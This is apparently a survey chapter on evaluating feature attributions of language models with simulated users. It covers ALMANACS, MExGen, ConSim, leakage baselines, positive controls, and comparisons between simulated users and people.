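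To weaken the task prior, the *ALMANACS* benchmark by Mills and colleagues uses questions with no objectively correct answer. It covers 12 topics related to AI safety, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions, power seeking and sycophancy. Each topic has 15 templates, each a short scenario with five gaps to fill. In one, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single person, and the gaps determine who they are and what follows from saving them. The analysed model must answer yes or no, and the benchmark records the probability the model gives to "yes".

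Every template produces 500 questions for learning and 50 for testing. The test questions include phrases that never occur in the learning questions, so copying the answer to a similar question is less likely to work. Mills and colleagues also kept only the templates on which logistic regression, a simple statistical model, made the least accurate predictions.

The simulated user was GPT-4. For each test question, its prompt contained the 10 most similar learning questions from the same template, with the analysed model's probability of "yes" and an explanation for each. The test question itself came without an explanation. If the analysed model's true probability is y and the prediction is ŷ, the score for a question is the KL divergence

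KL = y ln(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − ŷ)].

A score of zero means a perfect prediction, and higher scores are worse. If the model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and the simulated user predicts 0.6, the score is about 0.09, which is close to the averages in the benchmark.

The analysed models were Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion). Both are now very old. The table gives the mean score over the 12 topics.

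| Explanation on the 10 examples | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Attention, top 25 tokens | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients, top 25 tokens | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Model's own written reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |

No explanation reliably improved the predictions, and the effect of attributions varied by topic. For Flan-Alpaca, attention improved the score from 0.11 to 0.08 (lower is better) on questions about who was to blame in a personal conflict, but worsened it from 0.19 to 0.22 on sycophancy.

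The apparent harm from Vicuna's written reasoning comes from a single topic, questions about the model's awareness of its own situation, where the KL score rose from 0.12 to 0.27. Without that topic, the mean would be 0.08, the same as with no explanation. On the same questions, the average gap between predicted and true probabilities was 0.12 both with and without the reasoning. A few confident mistakes could explain why only the KL score got worse. Predicting 0.01 when the truth is 0.8 scores 3.2, 35 times the penalty for predicting 0.6. Studies that use KL divergence should also report the average gap so that readers can recognise such cases.

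GPT-4 could use a good explanation in this format. Mills and colleagues replaced the analysed model with a formula that added up a score for each of the five gaps. A vague description of the formula reduced the KL score from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. The attributions therefore probably failed because of what they contained.

*ALMANACS* gave the simulated user the top 25 tokens as a bare list, without their scores or whether each had pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no". For a question about a medicine with a poisonous ingredient, the list included "would", "choose", a question mark, and "post" and "pon", two pieces of "postpone". Most of these tokens come from the wording shared by every question in the template, not from the phrases that vary, so the list can hardly help anyone predict how the answer changes when those phrases change. *ALMANACS* is good evidence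 against presenting attributions this way, but it provides much less evidence about signed numerical scores for whole phrases.

### Sentences, single words and written reasoning

Hong and Roth gave their simulated user longer pieces of text. They paired each of 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages with a follow-up question on the same passage. They analysed Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral and Qwen2.5 (7 billion each), and used GPT-5-mini as the simulated user. It read the original question, an analysed model's answer and an explanation of that answer, then predicted the same model's answer to the follow-up question.

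The attributions came from MExGen, which scores sentences first and then words. A fixed template turned the top-ranked unit into a statement such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'." A hybrid version quoted the top sentence and then named its top word. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence. For comparison, the analysed models also wrote their own explanations, either reasoning step by step before answering (a chain of thought) or justifying the answer afterwards (a post-hoc rationale). The table gives the gain in percentage points. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer.

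| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution: top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution: top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution: fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

One of the paper's examples shows why single words failed. A model is asked who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805 and answers "Arthur Woolf". The top word is "Arthur", which adds nothing to the prompt because the simulated user already knows it from the answer. The top word in the paper's other worked example is also part of the answer.

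In the engine example, the top sentence mentions the patent and also says that Woolf invented a method for reducing heat loss in 1804, so a follow-up question about the method would be easy to answer. The fluent rewrite keeps the patent but drops the method. It lost most of the benefit, as expected if sentences help mainly by supplying facts from the passage. The simulated user did not have the passage, which supports this explanation.

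The random-feature baseline, which Hong and Roth ran only for Llama, limits how much this explanation can account for. The top-ranked sentence scored 12.5 points higher than a random one, and the hybrid version beat its random counterpart by 4.9 points. Top-ranked single words did about as badly as random ones. MExGen's choice of sentence clearly mattered, but the top sentence usually contains the answer to the original question, so a plain text search for the answer would often find the same sentence without access to the model. Sentences found that way would be a stricter control than random ones.

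The hybrid result is harder to explain because the hybrid contains the same quoted sentence as the sentence version, plus one word, yet for Llama the gain was only about half as large. A user who only extracted information from the explanation would not lose 8 points because of an extra word. GPT-5-mini evidently also responded to the form of the explanation, perhaps by giving too much weight to the word presented as important.

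Replacing GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulated user changed the gains even more. The gain from Llama's top sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, the same as the hybrid's, while the chain of thought still gave a gain of 17.9 points. Given the top sentence, the two simulated users made the same prediction for only 29 per cent of the questions. The explanations ranked in mostly the same order with both users, but the 17-point gain from attributions is specific to GPT-5-mini.

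Chains of thought probably did best because they often describe what the passage does and doesn't contain. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the simulated user invented a date. With the chain of thought, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Post-hoc rationales are about 30 per cent shorter on average, and those printed in the paper mostly restate the answer and its immediate support. Neither kind of explanation is a feature attribution, so their gains are not evidence that attributions work.

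### When the student and the prompted user disagree

Hong and Roth also tested the explanations with trained students. For each analysed model, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate the analysed model's answers, and another to imitate both its answers and the explanations. At test time, both copies received the passage and the follow-up question but no explanation. The table shows the additional gain, in points, from training on explanations for two of the analysed models, with the prompted user's gains for comparison.

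| Explanation | Llama, prompted | Llama, student | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | −1.0 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |

The attributions that helped the prompted user most did not help the student. Qwen's attributions were no better, raising the student's score by at most 0.2 points. Hong and Roth say the two tests disagree because the prompted user can use an explanation immediately, while the student must generalize from many explanations to new questions.

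The student also had the passage and the prompted user did not, a simpler difference that may matter as much. Quoted sentences helped the prompted user a lot and the student not at all, which is what we would expect if they help by supplying facts from the passage. If the gain disappeared once the prompted user also had the passage, it came from those facts and not from learning about the model. If some of the gain remained, the two kinds of user really do learn different things from attributions.

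Hong and Roth also report that gains on the two tests correlate well for chains of thought, but weakly or negatively for attributions quoted in a template. These correlations deserve little weight because each rests on only six values (three models and two ways of scoring) and because the students' gains from attributions are so close to zero that their order is mostly noise.

The zero gains are also consistent with the earlier success with film reviews. In that case, highlights directed the student's attention to particular tokens, and sentiment words recur across reviews. Here the student learned to write out a sentence from one passage, which is little help in predicting how the model will treat another. A student's gain depends on how the researcher builds the explanation into its training, and a poor choice can make a useful attribution look worthless.

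### Choosing between them

| | Trained simulated user | Prompted simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | A new model for every explanation and control | A long prompt for every prediction |
| Explained examples | 10 for a small decision tree; hundreds or thousands for text | 1 to 10 per prediction |
| What a gain reflects | Patterns that this training method can extract | Information that this model can use on reading, including facts about the task |
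| Typical false gain | Extra training signal that even random highlights provide | Text from the input that the user would otherwise lack |

Neither trained students nor prompted users always require fewer resources. The film-review comparison required 140 trained students to cover ten conditions, several kinds of student and two amounts of data, although each student was small by current standards. A full run of *ALMANACS* needs 9,000 predictions per condition for each analysed model, so the control and four explanations require 45,000 prompts, each with 10 worked examples. For a new attribution method, a prompted user is quicker to set up, since the researcher only has to write the scores as text. Each attribution takes the same compute for both kinds of user, but a student needs many more attributions.

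The two also differ in prior knowledge. A recurrent network trained from scratch learns about film reviews only from the teacher's outputs and highlights. GPT-5-mini can already judge a review or answer a factual question, which makes it more like a human reader but leaves less for an explanation to add.

A prompted user given an edited version of the input is the closer match for highlights that a person will read next to a single output. A trained student is more suitable when the claim is that attributions reveal regularities across many inputs. Either way, one simulated user is too few. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over students with different designs and amounts of data. Averaging over prompted users also makes sense, because the gain was 16.9 points with GPT-5-mini but only 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1. The individual gains should appear beside the average, which can hide a disagreement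 that large.

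## Testing whether the simulated user uses the explanation

A simulated user can predict well because it can do the analysed model's task itself, or badly because it prefers one kind of answer regardless of the explanation. In both cases, its score is little evidence of the attribution's quality. Researchers can detect these problems by changing the prompt and checking whether the predictions change as they should.

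### ConSim's three phases

ConSim is a protocol for testing concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier's internal activity through themes such as "surgery" instead of scoring the words of one input. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used GPT-4o-mini as the main simulated user and divided each test into three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the prompt describes the task and names the classes, for example nurse, physician and surgeon. It may also list the concepts that matter most for each class.
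2. In the learning phase, the prompt shows 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, and may add the concepts behind each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, the user predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, with no explanations.

The classifier had misclassified half of the texts. Each prompt with explanations had an otherwise identical counterpart without them. Running more than 24,000 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and prompt cost only about 7 dollars.

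Explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores when the prompt included the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts.

### Matching the model's errors from class names alone

The 2026 follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined that suspicion. Poché and colleagues kept the three phases, added feature attributions and written rationales, and used four open models as simulated users. The models scored above 0.7 on several datasets even when the prompt contained only a task description and the class names.

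With 100 texts, half of them misclassified, a score of 0.7 means 70 matches. At most 50 can come from the correct outputs, so at least 20 must come from the 50 errors, which is 40 per cent. In general,

score = ½ × (share of correct outputs matched) + ½ × (share of errors matched),

so the share of errors matched is at least 2 × score − 1. The true share is higher if the user misses any correct outputs. A user that matches 90 per cent of those has to match 50 per cent of the errors to reach 0.7.

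The simulated users could not have learned these errors from the prompt, so they must have made many of the same mistakes independently. This is plausible because some texts are ambiguous and some dataset labels are probably wrong. When a label is wrong, the classifier's "error" is the sensible answer. Such texts are more likely to be among the errors, so balancing the sample makes them more common in it.

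Researchers can't assume that a simulated user with no information about the classifier will score 0.5 on a balanced sample, so they have to measure its score when it sees only the class names. If that score is 0.70, a score of 0.72 with explanations is an improvement of only 0.02, rather than the 0.22 they would calculate from a baseline of 0.5.

### Whether explanations change the predictions

The follow-up compared prompts with and without LIME word attributions, using the same 20 examples and outputs in both. The attributions significantly improved the predictions of only one simulated user, Qwen-3.5-9B. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 showed no significant change, and Llama-3.1-8B did significantly worse with attributions.

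The protocol also failed to distinguish good attribution methods from bad ones. Poché and colleagues tested ten methods with Qwen-3.5-9B, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant. Either the ten methods are about equally useful for this task or the simulated user made little use of any of them. Adding a version with shuffled scores would help to tell which, because a user that relies on the scores should do worse when the scores are attached to the wrong words.

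Comparing individual predictions provides more evidence than comparing averages. Any two of the prompt types, which ranged from class names alone to full examples with explanations, led to the same prediction 77 to 90 per cent of the time. On IMDB film reviews, the simulated users nearly always gave the correct label but matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 per cent of texts.

Poché and colleagues propose a "shortcut hypothesis" to interpret their results, in which simulated users mostly answer from their task prior and explanations change the answers only slightly. Two other results fit this hypothesis. The clearest gains came from emotion labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a user's own judgement is a weaker guide. Making the request clearer, with an explicit instruction to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", generally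 lowered the scores.

Another piece of evidence is less convincing. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 71.2 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores weren't similar only because the explanations were equally uninformative. But anyone would expect a classifier to associate teeth with dentists, so the better-looking description may have added nothing either. The researchers also caution that their observations don't prove that the users ignored the explanations.

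The prompt's layout also affects scores. ConSim's original format listed all the texts first, then the concept scores as symbols such as "++", then the outputs, and asked for 20 predictions at once. The follow-up placed each text next to its output and explanation, replaced the symbols with words such as "Highly supportive", and asked for one prediction at a time. With Qwen-3.5-9B, scores rose significantly for eight of the ten prompt types. A low score can therefore mean that the simulated user struggled with the format, which is easy to check by repeating part of the study in a second format.

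### Hiding the class names

To prevent simulated users from answering based on the class names, ConSim replaces "surgeon" with "Class_0", "nurse" with "Class_1" and so on. A user that sees only these labels can do no better than chance, so it has to work out what they mean from the examples and explanations. With these labels, GPT-4o-mini's scores clearly improved when it received explanations.

The improvement may come from learning how the classifier decides, or simply from learning that Class_0 means "surgeon", after which the user can classify the texts itself as before. To find out how much the second accounts for, Poché and colleagues created a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which has exactly one concept per class, named after the class. With real class names, the explanation of a "surgeon" output is "surgeon", which is useless, but with anonymised names, the same explanation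 reveals what Class_0 means without describing how the classifier reaches its decisions.

This baseline, a list of the class names, scored within 0.2 points of no explanation when the classes had their real names. When the names were anonymised, it helped the simulated user more than any genuine method did, scoring 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best concept method, a sparse autoencoder.

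This result also casts doubt on the original ranking of concept methods. In the follow-up, most of the difference between methods came from the anonymised prompts. A method that displays "teeth" for one class and "surgery" for another reveals both labels, while one that displays "Professor" for several classes doesn't. The ranking may therefore partly measure how easily the labels can be guessed from each method's words.

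Feature attributions could leak in the same way, although the follow-up tested them only with real class names. If the top-scoring words in the examples for Class_0 are "scalpel" and "operation", the user can guess the label. Banning the class names from explanations would not help, because synonyms reveal them just as well. Giving the key to both groups would make the comparison fair but would also bring back the original shortcut. A more practical option is to keep a baseline that contains only the key and require an attribution to beat it.

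Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling errors, choosing harder tasks and including such a leakage baseline. They also advise using several simulated users, favouring the more capable ones and reporting each one's results separately. Studies should repeat the test on enough random samples to get stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as significance.

The simulated users in these experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the findings may not carry over to the much stronger models now available. A stronger model might use an explanation better, but it might also solve the task more reliably without it, so it is hard to predict whether the shortcut would have a smaller or larger effect. The tested models had also almost certainly been trained on these well-known datasets or very similar material.

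### A simulated user that picks the best summary

A simulated user that answers from prior knowledge can score above the expected baseline, but a fixed preference can lower its score far below chance, as Urban (2026) found for generated text in *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*. The study analysed DistilBART, a small model that writes one-sentence summaries of news articles. The simulated user had to pick DistilBART's summary from five candidates. The other four came from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Flan-T5-XL, a human writer, and a different article.

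The simulated user was Selene-1-Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge the quality of text. Its prompt contained three example articles with DistilBART's summaries. In the second condition, each example also listed the sentences or phrases with the highest MExGen scores. The table shows how often the simulated user chose each candidate for 100 validation articles, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for the attribution format that worked best, which listed two phrases from each high-scoring sentence.

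| Candidate | No attributions (%) | Two top phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| Human writer | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| DistilBART (correct) | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Different article | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Random guessing would score 20 per cent. The rise from 6.4 to 8.6 per cent is about two articles, which is no larger than the variation between runs. Those runs reused the same 100 articles in a different candidate order, so their spread understates the uncertainty. On 200 test articles, accuracy was 6.2 per cent without attributions and at most 6.8 per cent with them.

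A simulated user that had only failed to learn DistilBART's style would score near chance. A score this far below chance means that something else determined its choices, and Urban concludes that it was a preference for fluent, detailed text. The simulated user's explanations of its choices don't help detect this preference. For an article about a magazine photo shoot, the simulated user correctly described DistilBART's summaries as concise and free of embellishment, then picked Llama 3's summary, the longest of the five, and praised it for avoiding unnecessary detail.

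Three variations tested other explanations for the failure. Selene-1-Mini derives from a Llama model, so it might favour Llama summaries. With the Llama 3 summary removed, it chose the human-written one most often, 41.6 per cent of the time, and DistilBART's 32.2 per cent of the time. Urban sees a weak signal in the DistilBART figure because chance among four candidates is 25 per cent. But the simulated user almost never chose the summary of a different article. That leaves three serious candidates and a chance level of about 33 per cent, so it chose DistilBART's summary no more often than chance would predict.

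In another variation, the examples included Llama 3's summaries, marked as not coming from the analysed model. Accuracy rose to 11.4 per cent, the best result when Llama 3 was among the candidates. Adding attributions lowered it again, to 9.2 per cent with sentence attributions and 8.0 per cent with phrase attributions.

Finally, the simulated user chose between two summaries at a time, in case five had been too many. It chose DistilBART's summary over Llama 3's in 17 of 200 comparisons, over the human writer's in 99 of 200 and over Flan-T5-XL's in 108 of 200. The last two results are close to the 100 expected from guessing, and a user that recognised DistilBART's style would have chosen its summary far more often. This suggests that the simulated user had not learned to identify the analysed model, a problem that its preference for fluent text had concealed. Urban, however, attributes the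 poor results to Llama 3's fluency and not to a general inability to recognise DistilBART.

The attributions were also not well suited to the task, because they identify the content that influenced a summary, whereas the user had to recognise how DistilBART writes. News articles put the main facts first, so every competent model draws on the same opening sentences. The top phrases could even lead the user to the wrong candidate. For a report on a police raid, they were "The boys, aged 13, 15, and 16" and the wording of a drugs charge. Llama 3's summary repeated both almost exactly, while DistilBART's referred to "three teenage boys" and "a drugs raid". A user that expected DistilBART to reuse the top phrases would therefore pick Llama 3's summary.

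The thesis therefore provides little evidence about MExGen's faithfulness. It covers one small simulated user, compressed to 4-bit precision, and one summarisation model that often invents facts. Its practical lesson is that researchers should examine which wrong answers a simulated user gives. If most of the wrong answers are the same option, they should remove that option or balance the candidates for length and fluency before testing any explanation.

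### A synthetic model with known weights

When an explanation produces no gain, the explanation may be useless or the simulated user may be unable to use it. A positive control distinguishes these possibilities by giving the user an explanation known to contain the right information. If the user's predictions still don't improve, a zero gain with real attributions is not evidence that the attributions are useless.

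In *ALMANACS*, Mills and colleagues provide such a control by replacing a language model with a formula. The formula assigns a number to the phrase in each of a question's five gaps, multiplies it by a random weight for that gap, adds the five results and converts the total into a probability of answering "yes". Because the researchers chose the formula, they knew exactly what a correct explanation should contain.

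The experiment used two explanations, one vague and one exact. The vague one described how strongly each gap influenced the answer and in which direction, and named the phrases with the highest and lowest values. The exact one listed the weights and the value of every phrase in the learning questions. Neither covered phrases that appeared only in the test. The table shows the prediction error as KL divergence (lower is better).

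| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no explanation | 0.54 |
| Average of the learning answers | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 0.35 |
| GPT-4, vague explanation | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, exact weights | 0.16 |

Without an explanation, GPT-4 did worse than a rule that gives the same average answer to every question. One possible reason is that it predicted sensible answers to the scenarios, whereas the formula's weights were random. When GPT-4 was given the exact weights, its error fell by 70 per cent. It could therefore apply an explanation to new questions and, if that reason is right, do so even when the explanation conflicted with its default predictions.

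This control has a narrower scope than the benchmark. Its explanations were written to be clear and described the whole formula, while an attribution lists scores for the words of one input, so a simulated user that can use these explanations may still fail to use attributions. A control for an attribution study should use the same format as the real explanations. For instance, a researcher could build a film-review classifier from a few word weights and give "festival" a large positive one. The highlights would be faithful by construction. For "a dull festival film", a simulated user that relies on the highlights should predict "positive", while one that judges the review itself should predict "negative".

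### Swapping explanations between models

A user may also make full use of an explanation and still learn nothing specific to the analysed model. Swapping explanations between models tests for this. Hong and Roth swapped step-by-step reasoning, which is free text and not an attribution. Llama's reasoning gave a gain of 24.0 points for Llama and an average gain of 18.2 points for the other two models, so 5.8 points of the gain seem specific to Llama.

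The full results suggest a smaller number. Each column of the table shows the gains, in points, for predicting one model.

| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

The figures of 24.0 and 18.2 come from the same row, so they compare gains for different analysed models, and gains are easier to achieve for some models than for others. This comparison can be misleading. In Mistral's row, Mistral's reasoning gave a gain of 18.4 points for Mistral itself and an average of 20.4 for the other models, which could wrongly suggest that the reasoning describes the other models better than it describes Mistral.

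Comparing explanations within a column avoids the problem, because the questions, the answers to predict and the score without explanations all stay the same. In every column, the analysed model's own reasoning did best. It beat the average of the explanations from the other two models by 3.1 points for Llama, 1.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen, so only 6 to 13 per cent of each gain over the score without explanations was specific to the analysed model. This estimate is uncertain, since Qwen's own reasoning beat Mistral's by only about five questions out of 1,204.

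Hong and Roth likewise conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task. Explanations should be swapped only where both models gave the same answer, as in Mayne and colleagues' study. Otherwise, the borrowed explanation may support an answer that the analysed model did not give, and the resulting confusion would look like a benefit of the model's own explanation.

### Checklist

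The first two tests below require no attributions, so a researcher can run them before paying to compute any.

| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Give the user only the task description and class names | It scores almost as well as with examples and explanations |
| Explain a synthetic model with known weights, in the format of the real study | Predictions do not improve |
| Count how often the user picks each answer | One answer dominates, or accuracy is well below chance |
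| With anonymised classes, add a baseline that only names them | The attribution does no better than the baseline |
| Swap in another model's explanation of the same answer | The gain hardly falls |
| Repeat part of the study with a different prompt layout | The gain disappears or the ranking of methods changes |

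## Comparing simulated users with people

A simulated user can pass every test in the checklist and still respond to explanations differently from people. Researchers can only check this by giving both the same task with the same explanations, and few have done so. *ALMANACS* is the main comparison that used feature attributions of language models. The others used attributions of simpler models or free-text explanations.

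### Three levels of agreement

People and a simulated user may agree on individual items, on the ranking of explanation methods, or on the size of the gain from each method. They can agree on one of these and not on another, as in these invented results for 100 yes/no items. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of correct predictions.

| | No explanation | Method A | Method B | Same answer as people (%) |
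|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 70 | 64 | |
| Simulated user 1 | 60 | 70 | 64 | 55 |
| Simulated user 2 | 80 | 84 | 81 | 60 |
| Simulated user 3 | 60 | 65 | 68 | 92 |

User 1 reproduces both gains exactly but gets different items right and wrong than people do. User 2 ranks the methods correctly but gains 4 points and 1 point, compared with 10 and 4 for people. User 3 nearly always gives the same answer as people but ranks the methods in the wrong order.

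A little algebra explains the rankings. If a simulated user's score for each method is the human score plus some error, then

simulated gap between A and B = human gap + (error for A − error for B).

User 2 scores far too high with both methods, by 14 and 17 points. These errors differ by only 3 points, less than the human gap of 6, so User 2 still ranks the methods as people do. User 3's errors are smaller (−5 and +4), but they differ by 9 points, so its ranking is reversed. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which compares 14 multimodal models with people across five explanation studies, gives similar conditions under which a simulated user preserves a human ranking. A simulated user is therefore most likely to misrank methods that are about equally useful to people.

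Agreement on items also needs a correction for luck, since two people tossing coins would agree on half of all yes/no questions. Cohen's kappa makes this correction:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance agreement is 50 per cent, an observed agreement of 60 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.2. The natural comparison is the kappa between two people, since people also disagree with each other.

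### People and GPT-4 on the same prompts

In *ALMANACS*, Mills and colleagues hired 10 college-educated labellers for 40 hours each to predict Flan-Alpaca's answers, the same task they gave GPT-4. The labellers answered 1,848 prompts about 375 questions from five of the twelve topics. Each prompt contained the same 10 worked examples that GPT-4 received, and the labellers typed in the probability that Flan-Alpaca would answer "yes". They also saw the same kinds of explanation, including attributions and the model's written rationales.

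The labellers first had to pass three qualifying questions with deliberately helpful explanations. In one, the model always gave 0.9 when a vaccine was "significantly" more effective for the first group of patients, 0.6 when it was "marginally" more effective and 0.5 when it was equally effective. The explanations stated the reason. These questions served as a positive control for people, as the synthetic model did for GPT-4.

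Over all five topics, no explanation clearly improved the predictions of either people or GPT-4. Mills and colleagues treat this consistency as support for the benchmark. It is weak evidence, because a simulated user that ignored every explanation would have matched the human result just as well. GPT-4 never refers to the explanations it received in the three samples of its reasoning about Flan-Alpaca that the paper prints. Mills and colleagues also used a strict criterion for a clear improvement. They checked whether 95 per cent error bars overlapped, which can happen even when the difference between the conditions is significant.

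The results diverged on hiring decisions, where attributions and rationales helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4's error on that topic was already 0.02 without explanations, where zero is perfect, so it had almost no room to improve. If the prompts were spread evenly, the human result is based on about 74 answers per condition. It is also one of 20 combinations of topic and explanation, so it could be due to chance.

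GPT-4 predicted Flan-Alpaca better than people did in almost every comparison. Mills and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is better at picking up patterns from the 10 examples, and conclude that *ALMANACS* is more likely to produce false negatives than false positives. That is plausible for this design, since a user who can work out the pattern from examples needs an explanation less. The next comparison shows that it doesn't hold for simulated users in general.

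### A small gain in accuracy and a large one in confidence

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth tested GPT-4's free-text explanations of its own answers, not attributions. Their 28 student volunteers saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. For example, GPT-4 had answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up asked whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation.

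Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy figures rest on 700 judgments in each phase, so the gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions. Assuming that the judgments are independent, a rough 95 per cent interval is

0.020 ± 1.96 × √[(0.614 × 0.386 + 0.634 × 0.366) / 700] = 0.020 ± 0.051,

or about −3 to +7 percentage points. The result is compatible with slight harm, no effect or a useful benefit.

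However, Hong and Roth write in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans", and their conclusion mentions "measurable accuracy gains". Their results section describes "modest and uneven improvements", which is closer to the data. Across the seven types of follow-up question, the change ranged from −2 to +6 points, with only 100 judgments per type in each phase. They acknowledge that the small sample limits their ability to detect small effects.

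The rough interval could be too wide or too narrow. Participants seem to have answered the same questions in both phases, so a paired analysis would depend only on the answers that changed. If fewer than about 50 of the 700 changed, the gain would be significant, but the paper does not report how many did. But answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, which widens the interval. The explanations also always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

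The rise in confidence is the more worrying result. One participant reasoned that because an explanation "already compares mail carriers to more dangerous jobs", GPT-4 would call police officers dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A reader who feels much surer but is hardly more accurate may be worse off in practice, and an experiment that records only accuracy would not detect this.

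Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language model judges. The weaker judge gave the same yes/no answer as the participants 60 per cent of the time without explanations and 59 per cent with them. The stronger judge agreed with the participants about 57 per cent of the time on average in both phases. If chance agreement is near 50 per cent, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.2 or less. Hong and Roth do not report how often two participants agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much higher a judge could reasonably score.

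Agreement was worst on follow-up questions that reversed an assumption, like the one about the Oscars. Without explanations, both judges agreed with people on about a third of these questions. People were right 36 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, which suggests that many applied the same wrong rule. The instructions may have encouraged such a rule, since they listed "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a typical line of reasoning.

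The judges also appeared to gain far more than people, but more than half of the stronger judge's gain came from answering more questions. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, its accuracy on the full set of questions rose by an average of 16 points. People always had to choose "yes" or "no", but the judges could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as an error. Explanations raised the share of questions that the stronger judge attempted from 64 to 81 per cent. Scoring each refusal as a random guess instead would reduce its gain to about 7 points. A fair comparison would require both kinds of user to answer the same questions.

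### Attributions of simpler models

The best evidence that simulated users can identify useful attributions comes from tabular data. Chen and colleagues trained agents and also ran two human studies, each with 80 online workers, 20 per condition. Participants practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered 15 more without it. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the condition without explanations.

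| Question | Explanation | Agent's gain | People's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the output rise if this feature increases? | LIME | 39.4 | 20.8 |
| | SHAP | 4.6 | −7.2 |
| Do the training data contain the missing-age error? | SHAP | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| | LIME | 8.6 | 7.3 |

The agents identified the better attribution for both questions, including the reversal between LIME and SHAP. When the agents gained a lot, people also gained, though by different amounts. Small gains for the agents did not reliably predict gains for people. SHAP's 4.6-point gain for the agent became a loss for people, and LIME's 7.3-point gain on the second question was not significant. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to rely only on significant differences between agents.

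On the first question, participants also varied much more with LIME than with the other explanations. Some learned to use it well and others never did, so the average of 69.4 per cent is not typical of either group.

With SHAP, people answered the first question correctly only 41.4 per cent of the time, which is below 50 per cent even allowing for the 6.1-point margin of error. Some may have thought a positive score meant that increasing the feature would raise the output, but a positive SHAP score does not guarantee this. A trained agent is unlikely to be misled like this, because it learns from the correct answers how to read the scores and can learn to ignore them if they are useless.

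Chen and colleagues' third comparison is the least informative, although it appears to show the closest match. On the census records, LIME helped the agent about as much as it had helped Hase and Bansal's participants, but only the agent saw the scores for the test items. Because the tasks differed, the similar gains could be a coincidence.

Nofshin and colleagues tested their simulated users' predictions on people, using attributions of invented functions. To keep prior knowledge out of the experiment, they asked participants to treat imaginary aliens and presented the attributions as advice from an "alien researcher". Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left a median of 10 people per condition. The simulated users had predicted 17 differences between kinds of attribution, of which seven held for people and none was reversed.

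The ten predictions that failed may have been wrong, or the groups may have been too small to show the predicted differences. In one task, some participants got nearly all of the 30 test questions right while others scored around 15, as if guessing. Nofshin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the top-scoring half of each condition, and 13 of the 17 differences held.

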